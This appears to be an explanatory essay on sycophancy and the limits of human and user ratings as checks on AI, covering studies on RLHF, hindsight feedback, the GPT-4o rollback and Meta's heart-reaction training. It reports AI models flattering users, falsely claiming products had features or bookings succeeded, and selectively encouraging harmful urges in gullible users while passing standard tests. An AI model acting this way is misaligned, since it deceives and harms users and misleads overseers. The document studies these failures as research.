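In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception, false statements and unsafe plans by agents. Groups of three raters reached 62.5% accuracy without AI help, and Anthropic's model Sonnet reached 65.3%. The groups and Sonnet made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

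In one condition, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but on the items Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 of the study's 3,957 items. Unassisted raters would have corrected about 500 of these, and assisted raters only about 280. On detailed plans that were unsafe, the raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. Offering alternatives did little to prevent these declines. On a test of deception, when Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

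Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish cause and effect, but they saw nearly the same drop with a different form of assistance from Google's Gemini. Adding a second AI model would not fully replace the lost human corrections, because the errors of Sonnet and Gemini were more strongly correlated (0.60) than those of people and models (0.41).

The overlap may be larger when a model checks its own work. OpenAI has trained a code reviewer that can run programs and search a whole codebase, and it reviews every code change proposed inside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that the reviewer and the code writer are the same model, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews were positive. Running the code gives the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on the writer's reasoning. But if the model misinterprets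 what a program is supposed to do, it may write the wrong code and then approve it, and a developer who trusts the review has little reason to react negatively.

Asking raters to review their own choices is also a weak safeguard. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Most of the AI judges Wu tested noticed a swap when they could still see their earlier reasoning, but they missed more than half of the swaps when that reasoning was removed.

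An AI assistant can help raters recognise more of these errors, depending on how it presents its help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied people checking facts in answers from Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker handled the cases where it was confident and left the rest to people. On those harder cases, some people saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations but not its verdict. When the verdict was correct, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. Showing the verdict together with its reasoning or confidence led people to repeat the fact-checker's mistakes.

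Combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from people who saw only the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But in a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

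## Harm the rater approves of

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they were wrong to miss their sister's wedding over an old quarrel. One reply says they had every right to protect themselves. Another asks how the sister might have felt and suggests phoning her. The person understands both replies and prefers the first. Neither reply hides anything, and more time or an AI critic probably wouldn't change the person's choice. The first reply may harm them later, if the quarrel gets worse. It may also harm them immediately, by making them more confident in a view they had wanted to test.

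Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear even when it is untrue or against their interests. Researchers first measured it mostly as agreement with factual mistakes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a broader form they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with the user's literal words, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes that they think they did something wrong.

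### Flattering advice and the will to apologise

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

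A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. When the models took a clear side, they endorsed the statement 47% of the time. A typical model took a clear side in only about a fifth of its replies, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such replies affect readers. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The table compares participants who received endorsement with those who received disapproval.

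| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect on amends in the live chat was about half a point on a seven-point scale. In an exploratory analysis of messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

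Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Training a model on these ratings would train it to make people less willing to apologise.

The warmth of the wording did not change the effect on people's judgements. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among those who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", perhaps because of the style of the replies. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The flattery reads like analysis, so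 a rater may approve of it without noticing that it is flattery.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people more contrite, and the study can't separate this from the effect of flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the flattering model's instructions, which were to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable whatever they were. In the live chats, nobody outside the conversation had judged who was at fault, so some users may have been in the right and had little to apologise for. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, since the forum had already ruled against the person, but the participants had less at stake. All the participants lived in the United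 States, and the researchers measured intentions right after the exchange, not whether people later reconciled.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University agreed that training on user preferences predictably produces sycophancy. But Meng questioned the human baseline, according to extracts in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), because people flatter one another too, and highly rated online comments or expert answers may not reflect how people treat each other in real life. Cheng and colleagues replied that they had chosen people with no stake in the dispute because many users expect an AI to be a neutral outsider. They also got similar results with paid online workers as the baseline. The choice of baseline affects how sycophantic the models look, but not the experiments, which compared two kinds of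 AI reply.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Even if raters like agreement only slightly more than correction, the trained model can end up far more agreeable than that preference would suggest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show why in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider prompts that contain a false belief, either stated openly or implied by a question such as why so-called experts lie about climate change. Each answer either endorses the belief (A = 1) or corrects it (A = 0).

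RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with e^(r/β), where r is the score and β the strength of the penalty for drift. The rate of agreement therefore changes by

Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z.

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and Z is the average of e^(r/β), both calculated over the starting model's answers. Z is always positive, so agreement with the false belief increases exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high scores. If optimisation is gentle, agreement increases when agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones.

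Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and answers that agree all score 0.2 points higher than answers that correct it. Raters who choose agreement only 55% of the time would produce that gap. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, so the trained model agrees 65% of the time.

The increase depends on how unsure the model was before training. If it had agreed in only 0.1% of answers, the same training would raise the rate to about 0.7%. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the model was already unsure, and those are often questions on which the user would have benefited from a second opinion.

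Average scores can be misleading when optimisation is strong. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers score 0.2 points below the correcting ones, but the remaining 5% are charming enough to score 0.4 points above them. Agreement now has the lower average score, and training with β at 1 reduces it from 20% to 18%. With β at 0.1, the few charming answers become much more frequent and agreement rises to 42%. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would expect agreement to fall.

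Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in scores back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it, and what counts is the average over such pairs of

log( P / (1 − P) ),

where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. The logarithm gives extra weight to near-unanimous choices. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time on nine pairs but only 1% of the time on a tenth, the average is slightly negative, even though they mildly preferred agreement on most pairs. A few cases in which raters firmly reject flattery can therefore offset many in which they slightly enjoy it, at least if the reward model can fit all these preferences exactly.

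Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. If shared false beliefs matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. If they are right, that would be a reason to prefer ratings from contractors who judge other people's prompts over users' ratings of their own conversations.

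They tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They added a hint to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then used best-of-n, which selects the highest-scoring of n answers. Larger values of n made the selected answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, where corrections scored higher. The prompts were built to invite sycophancy, so the share would be much lower in ordinary use.

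One remedy that follows from the same mathematics is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the first example above, subtracting 0.2 would return the rate of agreement to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size changes the trained policy as little as possible while keeping sycophancy from rising. But the developer must detect both that the belief is false and that the answer endorses it, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The penalty is even harder to apply to the missed wedding, where there may be no fact to check.

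### Rating the outcome instead of the conversation

People may approve of advice before they know where it leads, so a developer could wait and ask them afterwards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the earlier judgement foresight and the later one hindsight. They compared the two by training small Llama models as shopping assistants.

In each scenario, a shop offers three versions of a product, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see every feature, though some are listed as unspecified. The customer can't see them and has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, along with a wish to pay as little as possible. The customer talks to the chatbot and then buys one of the three or nothing. True value, which the paper calls true utility, follows a simple rule:

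- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product does not meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

In one scenario, a customer was choosing among three televisions. Television A cost $1,860 and television C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. Television B cost $1,010, and its resolution was unspecified. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended C, the cheaper of the two known to have 8K resolution.

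A larger language model played the customer during training and chose which of two shops had given better service. When it chose right after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. By the end, one model averaged a rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a true utility of −0.71. Since no purchase is worth less than −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. Those customers would have done better to leave the shop without talking to the chatbot, but nearly all of them rated it highly.

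This example overlaps with partial observability, because the customer can't see the television's features. Liang and colleagues distinguish the two problems by when the value arises. A television's value comes from using it at home, so anyone who rates the conversation has to predict that value, and the chatbot can influence the prediction.

In their method, a simulator predicts the outcome of the customer's decision, and the customer gives a rating only after learning that outcome. Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing, and the utility is 0. If the chatbot instead claims that the cheapest one has 8K, and the customer is 95% sure this is true, the customer expects a utility of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Immediate ratings therefore reward the false claim. A rating given in hindsight reflects the actual utility of −1, because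 the television arrives without 8K.

This works even if the simulator is sometimes wrong. If it wrongly gave the television 8K resolution 10% of the time, the false claim would be worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, and honesty would score higher as long as the simulator was right more than half the time. The method depends on the simulator never reading the conversation. The chatbot can influence what the customer believes and buys, but not whether the simulator gives the television a feature it lacks.

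With simulated outcomes, the model that had reached a true utility of −0.71 ended at 0.18, and its average rating was 0.41 instead of 0.97. When Liang and colleagues replaced the simulator with the chatbot's own, much weaker model, true utility was still 0.12. Both results are poor, since the maximum was 1, but customers were better off with the shopping assistant than without it.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and all participants rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

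| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for RLHF as a check. Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so their ratings did not reveal that one of them was misleading most of its customers. Those ratings came from real people, but the preferences used in training came from a simulated customer. In a separate comparison on ten scenarios, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people every time. That is reassuring for shopping but is little evidence about more personal decisions.

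Simulation can also miss harm that the customer never discovers. In one scenario, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the two models that had them cost $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $950 one and told the customer that it was the only suitable choice. The simulated outcome showed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, so the customer was satisfied and never learned of the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues also tried revealing everything to the customer afterwards, but that seldom happens in real life.

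Simulating whether a television has 8K resolution is also much easier than simulating whether two siblings will be on speaking terms next year. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture longer chains of cause and effect, and that people with different tastes and tolerance for risk will value the same outcome differently. Hindsight can also be unfair, because good advice sometimes turns out badly and an unlucky person may mark it down.

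### Approval and regret in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined how often real conversations carry risks of this kind, and whether users approve of such conversations. Using a privacy-protecting tool, they had a Claude model classify 1.5 million conversations from a week of December 2025. They were looking for three forms of what they call disempowerment: false beliefs, value judgements that are not really the user's own, and actions that go against the user's values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next, so the study mainly measured the potential for these effects.

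Severe potential for harm was rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The false belief usually came from the user. For instance, a user would suspect that relatives or the police were following them, the model would emphatically confirm it, and the user would return with a larger suspicion. In other conversations, the model wrote the full text of a user's romantic messages, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Moderate or severe potential for harm was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where the rate was around 8%, compared with under 1% in software development. Anthropic says that AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast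 majority of cases.

The researchers found the above-average approval of such conversations in a separate set of more than 500,000 that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Approval was above average for each of the three effects when the researchers counted conversations with moderate or severe potential.

Ratings differed when there were signs that the potential harm had occurred. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then came back to write "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Approval of conversations like these was well below average. But most users who had adopted a false belief went on believing it, and approval of their conversations was above average, even when they had acted on the belief by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator.

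That difference limits how much hindsight can improve ratings. People who regret a message have recognised that its result was bad, so asking them later would produce a useful rating. But people who still believe that their family is spying on them would give the same high rating a month later, or perhaps a higher one. Simulating the outcome would help only if it convinced them that the belief was false.

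Users rate whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more challenging replies. People who seek validation may be pleased to get it, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The classifier is also imperfect, choosing the same severity level as human labellers 74% of the time and coming within one level 96% of the time. The share of rated conversations with such potential rose during 2025, especially from about June, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether new models, different users or more openness about personal problems explained the rise. The data do support the narrower conclusion that users do not reliably mark these conversations down, so a developer can't count on thumbs-down ratings to find them.

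The researchers also tested a standard reward model instead of raw user ratings, and having it choose from more replies barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. They generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the reward model chose the best from sets of up to all 32.

In Shapira and colleagues' terms, the covariance was close to zero. The reward model didn't show the strong preference for disempowering replies that user ratings would suggest, which counts in favour of Anthropic's training data. But it didn't work as a check either, because a disempowering reply was about as likely to win as before. The prompts were unlike ordinary use, and the grading model was noisy. It sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know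 best", so the real difference between the replies may have been smaller than the grades implied.

### The charge of paternalism

A serious objection to training agreeableness out of an assistant is that, if people like it, the developer seems to be overruling them for their own good. Adults are entitled to seek comfort, to take a friend's side of a story or to hand a tedious decision to someone else. Someone who has just left a violent partner may need support much more than a balanced account of both sides. Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could make a model seem less empathetic and less pleasant to use. If people stop using the model as a result, it can't give them good advice.

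Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They do not consider deference harmful in itself, and they suggest that the high ratings might reflect a robust human desire to defer. They also think that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own, even with good intentions, risks disempowering the user. A developer who responded to sycophancy by training a model to lecture people would cause the same kind of harm.

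But the objection depends on a thumbs-up expressing what the person wants, and often it expresses only what they wanted at that moment. In the shopping study, the same people who gave the misleading chatbot 3.74 out of 5 gave it 2.65 a few minutes later. A developer who trains on the second rating still defers to the customer's own judgement, and that judgement is better informed than the first.

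It also matters whether people have agreed to be flattered. Someone who asks for a pep talk has, but participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the flattering models objective, which suggests that they mistook flattery for a neutral opinion. People who don't realise that a model is flattering them haven't chosen flattery over honesty. A model that offered both and labelled them clearly would respect their wishes better than one that had learned from their ratings to disguise flattery as honesty.

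Advice can also affect people who don't rate the conversation. If a model advises a user not to call their sister, the user may be satisfied, but that doesn't show whether the advice was good for her.

None of these replies covers the user who holds a false belief, acts on it and never regrets it. The developer can't justify correcting that belief by appealing to what the user would later want, only by the fact that it is false and by the danger to the user or others. That justification is strong when someone is about to confront an imaginary stalker and weak when they overrate their own poetry. If the question is about values, such as whether to forgive a parent, there may be no error to correct. Sharma and colleagues would have the model help users work out what matters to them instead of giving a verdict, except in an acute crisis, where they put immediate safety first. Developers would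 probably have to reward that behaviour deliberately, since a user who asks "am I wrong?" may well rate a plain "no" more highly.

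## User ratings after release

Suppose a chatbot tells a user they were right to miss their sister's wedding, and the user presses the thumbs-up button. The company learns that this user liked this answer at that moment, but not why, and it usually has no second answer to compare with the first. It also doesn't know what the many users who left no rating thought.

### Who leaves a rating

Some of the most detailed figures come from *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study of the "Love" reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to its messages. Users add this heart by holding a finger on a message, and about one message in 1,000 gets one. Hearts were most common in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and bonding with the chatbot, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

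Thumbs-ups follow a similar pattern on Meta's character chatbots, which let people create AI personas and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *CharacterFlywheel* that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. When the chatbot asked a clarifying question, users tended to give the thumbs-up to the concrete answer that came later instead. Models trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions.

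A reward model trained on single answers can be almost as accurate as one trained on pairs. Han and colleagues took Anthropic's public comparisons of helpfulness, randomly kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the full pairs. But the labels came from people who had compared both answers, so the experiment doesn't show that hearts are as informative as raters' choices.

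### Ratings as an alarm

If a new version of a chatbot gets twice as many thumbs-downs on recipe questions as the previous one, engineers can read those conversations and look for the cause. Users are well placed to flag such problems because they often find out whether the answer worked.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much users' written complaints add to what a model can work out alone. They took 1,000 real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer and asked models to improve the answer, with and without seeing the objection. The stronger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it. A smaller model fixed it in 53% of cases with the objection and 26% without it.

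The researchers then took the cases where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge which revision was better. For the stronger model's revisions, the judge chose the corrected one only 34% of the time, though it could also declare a tie. A company that relied on this judge instead of its users would often have kept the fault. The 34% figure is uncertain, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automated decisions about which problems had been fixed. On errors that the researchers had planted, where that agreement was much better, the judge chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time.

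Complaints need sorting before anyone acts on them. In the same study, a model judged that slightly under half of the complaints contained a lesson that applied to everyone who asked the same question. Others reflected one user's preferences, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then explained that it should be vegan.

### How training on ratings weakens the alarm

Developers can also use ratings as a reward in training, but the ratings then become less useful for finding faults. Suppose that in every 100,000 answers, 800 contain a clumsy error and 200 contain a flattering one. If 10% of the users who get a clumsy error give a low rating, but only 1% of those who get a flattering error do, the company receives 82 low ratings. Suppose training the model on these ratings then cuts the clumsy errors to 200 but raises the flattering ones to 1,400, because people like them. Low ratings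 fall to 34, while total errors rise from 1,000 to 1,600.

A reward model that predicts ratings has the same weakness. Han and colleagues found that their model's average score predicted changes in the rate of hearts across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. They suggest using the score to stop releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on safety and factual accuracy. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly to earn hearts. Once Meta did, a higher score could also mean that the chatbot had learned to say goodbye more often.

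### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of ratings failing as a check is an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI usually tests small changes to training separately and then combines them. This update combined changes to how feedback was used, how the model remembered users and how recent its data was, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

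OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not publish the weights it gave each signal, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 below an honest one on the primary reward and 0.5 above it on user ratings. If the primary reward has 60% of the weight and ratings have 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher overall. With β at 0.1, training on the primary reward alone would cut the odds of flattery to about a twentieth of their starting value, while training on the weighted combination would raise them by about 22%.

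The new version did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run on fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, which compares versions on a small number of users before a full launch. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' unease because the users who had tried it liked it.

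- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update and finished the next day.
- **Saturday and Sunday:** Staff monitored early use, including user feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed its system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, according to Fortune.
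- **Friday 2 May:** OpenAI published its detailed account.

In that account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

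### What users noticed after the launch

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Several versions of the update had reached the A/B test. Users preferred the answers from one version, called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, so the two accounts differ on how clear the warning was.

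People began complaining publicly almost immediately after the launch. One user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. These complaints were also user feedback, but they described the fault in words and were visible to other people. Someone who receives a compliment in private may enjoy it and press thumbs-up, then find it worthless after seeing that the chatbot has called thousands of other people geniuses too. This may explain why the A/B test and the public reaction conflicted, although the most vocal users may also have had different tastes from other users.

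Users' complaints did not expose the whole problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, but Altman later wrote that the "last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. In March, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Those users were delighted, so their conversations would probably have been rated as successes, although anyone who read the emails could see that something was wrong.

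The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5*, from August 2025, lists less sycophancy among GPT‑5's main improvements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside experts also found the model safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. By then, OpenAI was also searching conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm.

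OpenAI continued to use user preferences in training. GPT-5 came with a router, which decides which model should answer each request. OpenAI says it continuously trains the router on when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and how often answers are correct. Including measured correctness gives the router some protection against learning to favor models whose answers please users but are wrong.

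OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

GPT-4o itself lasted until February 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, OpenAI had trained updates to the model on millions of users' choices between slightly different answers. Another Journal report, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, says early versions trained heavily on such choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. People involved credited the model with large increases in daily users.

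When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these customers preferred GPT-4o and needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to other models. It retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, citing low use. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. The company overruled some very enthusiastic users, but only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day.

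Neither newspaper describes OpenAI later blocking a launch because testers disliked a model that had done well in an A/B test. Such a case would be the clearest evidence that the company had changed how it makes launch decisions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list many changes to its models by date, including adjustments to how long they think, but outsiders can't tell from the list whether OpenAI has left any out.

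### Training on simulated users

OpenAI's update made the model flatter people in general. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings could also teach a model to treat some users worse than others.

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations and the users rated its replies. The researchers kept the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations, then trained the model to produce more replies like the best ones and fewer like the worst. They repeated this with the updated model until ratings stopped rising. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, so it suits thumbs-up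 data.

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | A ticket, from a booking tool that always failed | To hide the failure or discourage the trip |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
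| Politics | Answers to loaded political questions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the booking setting, users could not see the tool's error message (partial observability), and they gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned an error. After training, the assistant often said it had made the booking. At other times it asked for more details as though it had not yet tried, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training, and the researchers found the same in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

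Williams and colleagues doubted that most people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so they repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. Some had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users approved of harmful encouragement. The others gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the users were not explicitly described as gullible.

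A small group can have this effect because the model learns which reply gets approval for each prompt, and these prompts include the user's background. The group's size affects how often they appear in training, but not which reply its members rate highest. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

This behaviour is difficult to find. If the model mistreats 2% of users, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no mistreatment. The researchers ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their models, and the scores often hardly changed, even for models whose users had all rewarded harmful replies. With 2% of users in the gullible group, the therapy model scored the same as the original model.

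The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, it had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was getting better.

Filtering worked somewhat better. Before training, a second model, GPT-4o mini, read each conversation and removed those it classified as harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter often missed that behaviour. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned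 harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

These experiments can't show how often this happens in real products. Language models supplied all the ratings, following instructions that made harmful replies get high ratings, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so no user came back to complain after reaching the airport and finding there was no ticket. Nobody has measured what share of real users would reward harmful encouragement. The results do show that even a simple training method can teach a model to exploit such users if they exist and the model can recognise them.

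### Training on real reactions

Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions from real users, with measurable gains and clear side effects. Han and colleagues combined rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted heart reactions. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to the heart reward, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
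|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

With the largest gain, a million messages would receive about 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000, and the number containing "bye" would rise from 7,200 to 28,000. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the model learned to end conversations for no reason. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

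The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the middle version and 16% in the last. These percentages mean little because reward model scores have no natural zero, but helpfulness clearly fell further as the weight on hearts increased.

The reward model for hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals because people rarely like being refused. Filtering its training data helped only slightly with refusals, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

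Nie and colleagues took a more cautious approach with Meta's character chatbots. Their main reward came from trained raters' comparisons. They used predictions of users' behaviour only to help select training examples, because they considered models of user behaviour too easy to exploit as a direct reward. Of the eight versions that Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025, seven increased both how regularly and how much people used the chatbots. The largest increases were 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

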